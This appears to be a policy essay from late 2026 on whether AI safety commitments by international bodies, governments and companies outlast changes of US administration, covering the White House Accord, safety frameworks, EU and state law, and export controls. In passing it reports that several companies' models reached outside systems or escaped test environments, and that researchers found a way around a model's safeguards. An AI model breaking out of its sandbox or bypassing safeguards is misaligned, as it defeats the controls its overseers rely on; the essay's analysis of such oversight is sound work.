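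The decline of the American center now looks like a bigger danger to the Network than a formal exit. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still counted the United States as a member in July, but the three papers listed alongside it came from the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France. The members plan to write about AI agents next, and nine of them can do that without American help. But a seat in the Network is of little use to a future president if the American center has lost the staff to fill it.

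### The OECD and the Hiroshima reports

The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has the permanent staff and budget that the Network lacks. Its members adopted non-binding principles on AI in May 2019, during Trump's first term, and Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, endorsed them. The members updated the principles in 2024, when Biden was president. Trump does not appear to have renounced them since returning to office.

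A government can stay in the OECD and still drop what its predecessor agreed there. On 20 January 2025 Trump declared that the OECD deal on a global minimum corporate tax had no force in the United States without action by Congress. He did not withdraw the United States from the OECD. If he came to dislike the OECD's AI principles, he could probably treat them the same way.

The OECD also runs the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to publish answers to the same set of questions about how they manage the risks of their systems. The framework was updated in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of G7 technology ministers. The texts from the G7 leaders' summit in Évian the next month did not mention the framework, according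 to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

G7 leaders publish only what all seven can accept, so the omission does not show whether the United States objected. Officials had gone ahead with the update anyway, which fits the idea that technical work can continue without political attention. But the companies' answers are voluntary, and a company that sees leaders losing interest may stop replying.

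### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who review existing research and report every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments, companies and other groups. The Assembly created both without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. At the same session the United States demanded a vote on an unrelated resolution and was the only country to oppose it, so it could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution too.

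The American position soon hardened. The United States stayed away when the UN launched the dialogue that September and was the only country to push back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Kratsios, by then head of the White House science office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. At a summit in Delhi the same month, Kratsios said the administration would "totally reject" global governance of AI (New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects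 global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*).

The dialogue still met in Geneva in July, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States had voted against the panel but still sent an adviser from Kratsios's office, who spoke about economic growth and adopting AI.

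The General Assembly can outvote the United States, whereas the OECD and the G7 normally need its agreement. This makes the UN bodies harder for one government to stop, but it also means the United States has never committed to much there, so a president can ignore the panel's findings without breaking a promise.

| Body | What it rests on | US position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Network | Mission statement of 2024 | Member, but absent from the joint test on AI agents |
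| OECD | Treaty signed in 1960 | Member |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | G7 agreement, run by the OECD | G7 member; no known objection |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Voted against appointing its members |
| UN dialogue | General Assembly resolution | Opposes it, but sent an adviser in July 2026 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI | Adopted by UNESCO's members in 2021 | Due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026 |

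The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in its first report because they thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. Avoiding recommendations may help the panel last, but it will also make the panel easier for governments to ignore.

Neither UN body is sure to last, because supporters will have to win the Assembly's backing again for both. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised noted that the dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The panel members' terms end on 11 February 2029, 22 days after the next US president takes office.

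In Barbados on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with credible, independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should use the panel and the dialogue to build this cooperation (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

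However, international bodies also change leaders. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to press for the framework.

### Which AI bodies were on Trump's list?

In January 2026, Trump ordered the US to leave 66 international bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. A few do some work on AI. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, has issued statements on AI, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps countries improve their cybersecurity. The UN bodies on the list include the trade and development agency UNCTAD, which advises poorer countries on technology; the UN University, which researches AI policy; and the Chief Executives Board, through which the heads of UN agencies coordinate their work.

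Trump did not withdraw the US from the bodies that matter most to AI commitments. The withdrawal list in the Federal Register does not include the OECD, the Network, the new UN panel and dialogue, or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that develops technical standards.

The list was also less sweeping than its length suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of these on the list. Most of the other non-UN entries were forums, funds and coalitions. The list also included the UN University and the Chief Executives Board, which have no member states, so the United States was not a member of either. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas observe that Trump kept the country in large organisations where it has a lot of influence, such as the World Bank. The OECD and the ITU fit that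 pattern.

But the list shows that obscure technical work does not protect a body from US withdrawal. It includes the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, the International Cotton Advisory Committee and a forum of European highway laboratories, none of which had caused much public controversy. They came up because Trump had ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation to which the United States belonged. The memorandum says that the review is continuing, so the Network could be added in a later round.

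Most of the 66 bodies will carry on without the United States, according to Farand (2026), in *US presidency*, but how much they can do will depend on whether other countries replace American funding. The effect of Trump's order is hard to isolate because, as Galbraith noted in Verfassungsblog, the administration was already disengaging from some of these bodies. Lawyers dispute whether Trump could leave the climate convention this way, but they generally agree that a later president could rejoin most of the bodies on the list.

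### What usually happens after an exit

Countries rarely leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, with no increase in recent years. Countries usually left after failing to change an organisation from inside. They were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members or when their power was declining. Populism and nationalism did not systematically lead to exits.

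By some calculations, governments carry out about 10 percent of their threats to leave international bodies. In 2018 Trump threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, then called off the exit after winning lower costs for the United States. The other members of an AI body should therefore expect some threats to be demands for different terms, and they may have to decide how much of the original commitment to trade away.

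About half of the countries that left international bodies eventually came back. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959 and returned in 1962, but the first American absence from UNESCO lasted about two decades. In AI, that would be long enough for a body's original work to become irrelevant.

One exit seldom destroys an organisation. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), also by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, followed 532 organisations from 1909 onwards and found that withdrawals did not, on average, raise the risk of death. The risk rose when a founding member left but fell when an economically powerful member left, apparently because the others made reforms or the departing country returned. The United States is both a founder of the Network and its most powerful member, so the two findings conflict on whether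 its exit would endanger the Network.

The comparison has other limits. The data cover only treaty-based organisations with a secretariat, and the Network has neither a treaty nor a secretariat. It is also small and young, and earlier research cited in the study found such organisations more likely to die. Survival is also a low standard. The study counts an organisation as dead only if it has fewer than three members, dissolves its secretariat or goes ten years without a full meeting, so a body could do nothing useful for most of a decade and still count as alive.

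Other members may also follow a powerful country out. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017. Most exits do not spread like this, and the eight may have shared Britain's complaints rather than followed its lead. Still, even two or three institutes following the United States out would badly weaken a small network.

Keeping a seat open weakens the deterrent to leaving, because a government that expects the other members to welcome its successor back has less reason to worry about lasting damage. Making it hard to return might deter some exits, but it would also punish a later government that wanted to cooperate. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise organisations to stay open to countries that leave. Edie Hofmeister, a lawyer whom Farand interviewed, warns that repeated departures and returns could erode trust in American leadership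 over the long term.

Countries may also turn to other organizations while the United States is absent. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative with tentative headquarters in Shanghai. No Western country took part, and participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought it had more to do with appearances than clear commitments. If it grows, though, a future American president may want to rejoin other AI bodies for the same reason Biden rejoined UNESCO.

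## The case for building commitments into company practice

International bodies can agree on how to test an advanced AI model, but the companies that build the models do most of the testing, and elections do not change who runs those companies. Supporters of building commitments into company practice therefore want governments to get firms to adopt their commitments. Once a company has hired a testing team, built the tests into its release schedule and advertised them to customers, a manager who wants to stop testing has to explain why to colleagues and customers, even if the government that asked for the tests has left office.

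Trump's return to office in January 2025 was an early test of this idea. Biden had obtained promises from AI companies in 2023 and then issued an executive order. Trump revoked the order, but he could not revoke the promises because the companies had made them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the promises stayed in place.

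### Three pledges

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledge in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises by these seven companies. They would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share what they learned about risks. They would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They would also help outsiders report flaws, develop ways to label AI-generated content, publish their systems' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues.

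At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea obtained a second pledge from sixteen companies, including firms from France, China and the United Arab Emirates. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeats the 2023 promises almost item by item and adds more demanding ones. Each company would publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. If a company could not keep a risk below its own threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could change their approach, but they had to explain why in public.

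The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* had found only four companies with a framework. By the end of 2025 there were twelve, and four more companies had signed the pledge, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. By then Britain, the United States and South Korea had all changed governments. This is the best evidence that a company pledge can outlast the politicians who asked for it.

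It is also incomplete, because eight of the 20 signatories had not done what they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on devices. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original 16 signatories just after the deadline and found that most had not met every part of the pledge.

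The third pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Three of them had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems or gone beyond their test environments. As Mascellino describes it, the Accord calls for four layers of control:

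1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

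Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Its text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking the Accord. Companies also appeared free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

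Who wrote the Accord helps explain its light terms. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that Meta's chief executive was behind it. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, he had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and circulated a draft before the signing lunch. Companies are more likely to keep promises they wrote themselves, but they are unlikely to write demanding ones. Microsoft and Amazon executives attended the lunch, but neither company signed, although both had joined the two earlier pledges. Microsoft also signed the Paris Call, a declaration by governments and companies, that November.

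| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Outside checks | Testing before release, partly by independent experts | The same, and an account of how outsiders are involved | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Public reporting | Abilities, limits and suitable uses of each system | The same, and a safety framework | No duty to publish audit findings |
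| Labels for AI content | Yes | Yes | Not among the four layers |
| When to hold a model back | No rule | When risks exceed the company's own threshold | No rule |
| Oversight within the company | Not specified | Assigned roles and resources | Internal checking team and board committee |

Outside checking is the main commitment that survived from 2023 to 2026. The public lost the most, because the Accord does not require companies to publish a framework, which outsiders could use to show that a company had broken its commitments. The earlier pledges still formally stand, however, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the first signatories of all three.

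The Accord has become more specific since September. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that a White House task force adopted its charter in October and agreed dates with the six companies in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the dates are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

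If the companies keep to these dates, they will have staff and audit contracts in place two years before the next president takes office. That would not guarantee good audits, and the Accord as reported does not specify who audits the auditors. Desai (2026) raised this question in *Schellman CEO*, but runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and so has an interest in the answer.

### How well companies kept their word

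Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 pledge. They turned its eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators. Every company reported what its models could do, which also serves as marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US institute.

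These scores depend on disclosure, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would get no credit for it. The method was generous elsewhere, giving several companies full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce them. The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, since some companies might have done the same without it.

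The evidence stops 20 days before Biden left office, so the average of 53 percent describes how companies behaved while the government that had asked for the promises was still in power. It doesn't show whether they kept those promises after the change of government, and nobody appears to have repeated the assessment under Trump.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks that followed the Seoul pledge against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The standard is severe for a young industry, and the study graded what the documents promise, which may be more or less than what the companies do. But a company that matched the best of its peers on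 every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the gap could be closed by adopting what other companies had already written into their frameworks.

The frameworks' wording is a particular obstacle to making them last. Most say that a company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", and do not make clear who makes the final decision. A new chief executive could stop doing most of these things without breaking the policy. The frameworks were also weak on internal oversight. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. The Accord's internal team and board committee would fill part of that gap if the companies set them up properly.

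### Policies that companies have weakened

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had made their commitments vaguer or weaker without clearly justifying the change, although the Seoul pledge required them to give reasons. Several changes since the start of 2025 are well documented.

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The promise outlasted Trump's first term and all of Biden's. Google removed it on 4 February 2025, two weeks after Trump returned to office. Two of its executives justified the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they said democracies should win.

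In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework it had first published in December 2023. The new version allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date and released its Grok 4 model in July. The finished framework appeared in August.

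Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026. Its original policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The new policy dropped the promise to stop regardless of what others did, and said Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Outsiders can no longer count on Anthropic to stop, though they may learn more about its models than before because it also promised regular public reports on risk.

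### What holds a practice in place besides goodwill

Law is the firmest support for company commitments. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. A company can show it complies by following a code of practice, which requires it to give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Most of the large American developers signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although it still has to obey the Act.

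California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change, so the state now requires the explanations that Stelling and colleagues found missing. Companies must also report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

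These laws have limits. A company that breaks its own framework in California faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small beside the $30 billion or more that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September, according to Basu. And because the law holds companies to what they have written, it gives them a reason to promise less. A company that says only that it "may consider" pausing, instead of promising to pause at a defined threshold, probably cannot violate its framework by continuing.

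Relying on law also brings back the problem that company practice was supposed to avoid, since governments can change laws. An amendment to the EU's AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first of those duties would have started six days after the amendment took effect. Ursula von der Leyen's Commission proposed both the original Act and the amendment, so the delay did not require a change of leader. The amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose models, so the legal support for safety frameworks remains. In the United States, Trump's task force is challenging state AI laws, and some members of Congress want to block them.

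A company that sells the same model everywhere has to comply with EU, California and New York law at once, and no single election replaces all three governments. Gavin Newsom, who signed California's law, leaves office in January 2027, but the law will stay unless the legislature repeals it. A company that has built one testing process to meet several laws would save little by abandoning it when one of those laws no longer applies.

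Technical standards help for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues found that eight of the sixteen companies made models that generate images or audio. Six of the eight helped to run the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that sets standards for recording where content came from, and all six got full marks for the promise on labelling. Apple, which did not belong, got none. The six may have joined because they already cared about labelling, but a shared format is hard to abandon once cameras, editing software and websites all read it. No comparable format exists for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

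Insurers could play a larger role than they do. An insurer that covers harm caused by AI can require safety tests as a condition of the policy, and it will keep requiring them whoever is president, because it pays the claims. But in November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, and a company that cannot buy cover has no insurer to require the tests.

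Business customers have more influence today. Banks and hospitals routinely ask software suppliers for evidence of outside audits, and auditors can certify a company's management of AI against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. But customers mostly ask about risks to themselves, such as leaked data or wrong answers. A bank has little reason to pay a supplier more for checking whether its model could help someone attack a power grid.

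Governments can use their position as customers against a company's safety practices. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Other companies saw that they could lose government business by keeping a rule the government disliked.

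### Does competition erode pledges faster than elections do?

Anthropic refused the Defense Department and gave up federal business to keep two of its rules. In the same week, it dropped another rule, its promise to pause, largely because of its competitors. Critics of company pledges see this pressure as the main danger, because a rival may release a better model within a month, whereas American presidential elections happen every four years.

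Companies can revise their commitments within a single presidential term. OpenAI added its clause about competitors 16 months after first publishing its framework, and Anthropic's original promise lasted 29 months. Google's promise on weapons lasted more than six years, but it mostly ruled out products that Google was not selling, so Google gave up little business by keeping it until military contracts became more attractive.

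Clauses that refer to competitors make the problem worse, because one company's retreat can release the others. Suppose five companies each have a 90 percent chance of keeping a demanding promise in any year, and each is allowed to drop it once another does. If their decisions are otherwise independent, the chance that all five keep it for a year is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. Over four years it falls to about 12 percent. A government commitment with an even chance of surviving the next election would be much more likely to last. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry.

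Companies can also lose their leaders or change owners. Inflection signed the first White House pledge in July 2023, and eight months later Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. SpaceX has absorbed xAI. A new owner may have no interest in a promise the old managers made, and a company has no opposition party to remind it of that promise.

Defenders of company practice can point out that firms sometimes stop when no law requires it. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model. But OpenAI's models had already broken into outside systems by then, and Basu cites a *New York Times* report that its executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier. Public alarm seems to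 have persuaded the company to act when warnings from its own staff had not.

A joint pledge is supposed to solve the problem of competition, since no company falls behind if all of them accept the same delay. The Accord is too narrow to do this, because Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside it and it does not call for any delay. A law can cover every company selling in a market, which is one reason a firm that wants to be careful might welcome the Accord's remark about codifying its steps. Until such a law exists, a new government can reasonably expect the testing teams and auditors to still be at work, because they cost little compared with training a model, but it should not expect a promise to hold back a profitable model while competitors release theirs.

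## The case for partners preparing for a reversal

No treaty, statute or company pledge can stop voters from electing a government that opposes it. Some officials and analysts therefore assume that a partner will sooner or later drop its commitment, and look for ways to limit the damage in advance, which is known as hedging. A country that hedges might train its own testers, join agreements that work without the United States, or hold back part of what it has promised until the other side delivers.

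### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not check users' nationality on shared cloud servers, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Officials had acted after hearing of a way around the models' safeguards, reportedly found by Amazon researchers. Anthropic thought the flaw was too narrow to justify the order.

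Allies got no exemption from the block. British officials asked the White House for one and were told there was "zero chance". Samsung, SK Hynix and South Korea's internet security agency had joined Anthropic's early-access programme on 2 June. They lost access about ten days later, before they had started using the model, Herald Business reported. Lutnick eased the block after two weeks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, and both models were available again on 1 July.

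A partner that has prepared for a new president is also better prepared for the current one to change course. The administration that ordered the embargo on Anthropic's latest models had promised only a year earlier to spread American AI around the world, and no election had taken place in between. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argued that the order had badly damaged that strategy. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of foreign email, and recalls that European distrust persisted even after Barack Obama's reforms.

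Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, thought the order reflected either a real security concern or an overreaction, and rejected the idea of a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also told reporters that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," but said Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to diversify (Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)).

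Other governments treated the order as a warning about security. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called it a further reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty and said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called national AI capability the central question for defence (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). South Korea's science ministry discussed the order at a meeting on 15 June, amid concern that governments would start to control AI models as they control semiconductors (The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*).

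### Agreements that can start without the United States

A treaty's rules on entry into force can give one country a veto over everyone else. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it is still not in force. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrial countries that produced 55 percent of that group's emissions in 1990. After George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the others could reach 55 percent only with Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the EU had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

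The Council of Europe's AI convention avoids this problem because its threshold of five ratifications does not depend on any particular country. A threshold based on computing power would recreate it. Nolan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. If a treaty required ratification by countries with 55 percent of that capacity, all countries other than those two would together fall far short.

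Governments can also form a coalition without waiting for the country most likely to leave. Many of the countries trying this on AI call themselves middle powers, meaning they have some influence over world affairs but much less than the United States or China. In September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a joint appeal, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before companies release advanced models, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when models reach agreed levels of ability.

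Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September. The signatories, which included Germany, Canada and Singapore, had few companies that could build the models they wanted to control.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron brought companies into the next attempt. On 9 November about 50 people, most of them on video, joined a meeting at the Élysée Palace and agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

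The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one.

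Comparing the two declarations with the membership of the Network shows how differently these governments have hedged.

| Member of the Network | September call (list of 21 September) | Paris Call (list of 10 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Signed | No |
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| European Union | Commission president signed | No |
| France | No | Signed |
| Japan | No | Signed |
| Kenya | Signed | No |
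| Singapore | Signed | No |
| South Korea | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Signed |
| United States | No | No |

Both declarations were open to later signatures, but Canada was the only member of the Network on both lists. Japan has also maintained close ties with the United States as a member of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains. Britain is likewise pursuing a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Macron that AI would top the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 (10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026)). The G20 includes the United States and China.

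The Paris Call contains three main promises by governments, researchers and developers. The first is to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, using existing bodies such as the Network. The second is to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. The third is to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to share early warnings of serious incidents.

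Companies promise to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut down any model they control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and consistent with existing practices, so a company could probably keep this promise without changing anything. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation between governments would help.

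Stanciuc reported that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thought it lacked enforcement power. The declaration is also weaker than the September appeal, which called for mandatory testing and a possible international institution. The softer wording may have been needed to get the companies to sign.

The Paris Call is useful as a hedge because it doesn't need American approval to operate, and a later president could sign it. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have made promises to foreign governments that the next US election will not cancel. But the June order showed that the US government can stop an American company from keeping such a promise. If Lutnick sent a similar letter, Anthropic could not show its newest model to a French evaluator without a licence.

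The signatories also face changes of government. Macron leaves office in May 2027. Two leading French politicians, Gabriel Attal (the candidate of Macron's party) and Jordan Bardella (National Rally), called for AI sovereignty after the June order, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). If elected, either would have reason to keep funding French AI, but not necessarily to spend time on a predecessor's declaration about testing.

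### Ties below and outside the federal government

A partner can keep several channels open so that no single official can close them all. The most familiar channel is cooperation between testing agencies, which the British and American institutes continued after both countries changed governments. Governments are also dealing directly with AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, in February 2026, and the two sides agreed to start official cooperation when the company opened its Seoul office (Digital Today's *Anthropic Seoul office faces early test as export controls seen easing*). On 18 June, six days after the export order, Anthropic updated its announcement of the office with details of a memorandum of understanding with the Korean government.

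That memorandum could be useful for research and training even if another order blocked the newest models, but it would help much less with regaining access to them. In June, the EU had to negotiate access with the White House because Anthropic was not free to restore it.

American states offer another route, although they have used it more for climate policy than for AI. California and Quebec have linked their carbon markets since 2014, and the link survived both American exits from the Paris climate agreement. The first Trump administration sued to end it and lost in federal court in 2020. The judge found that the arrangement was not a treaty, which the Constitution forbids states to make. California could try something similar on AI, such as by agreeing with European regulators to classify incidents the same way. Its law already requires large developers to report serious incidents, but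 Trump's task force would probably challenge a deal with foreign regulators.

### Computing capacity and testing skill

A country that can train, run and test models at home loses less when a foreign government cuts it off. Nolan cites figures from EU institutions showing that the EU gets more than 80 percent of its technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing from other countries. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed laws to support European chips, cloud services and AI. It wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and envisages €422 billion of investment over a decade, but has not confirmed who will pay. Under the proposal, only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard.

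Canada published its own strategy the next day. The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* puts its cost at $2.3 billion, including a national supercomputer. RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026) quotes a promise of infrastructure "operated under Canadian control and Canadian law". Djuric's *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (2026) reports that the plan would also treat AI as critical infrastructure, like energy and defence. In South Korea, which makes many of the world's memory chips, experts urged the government to use that position and develop a Korean model (The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026)).

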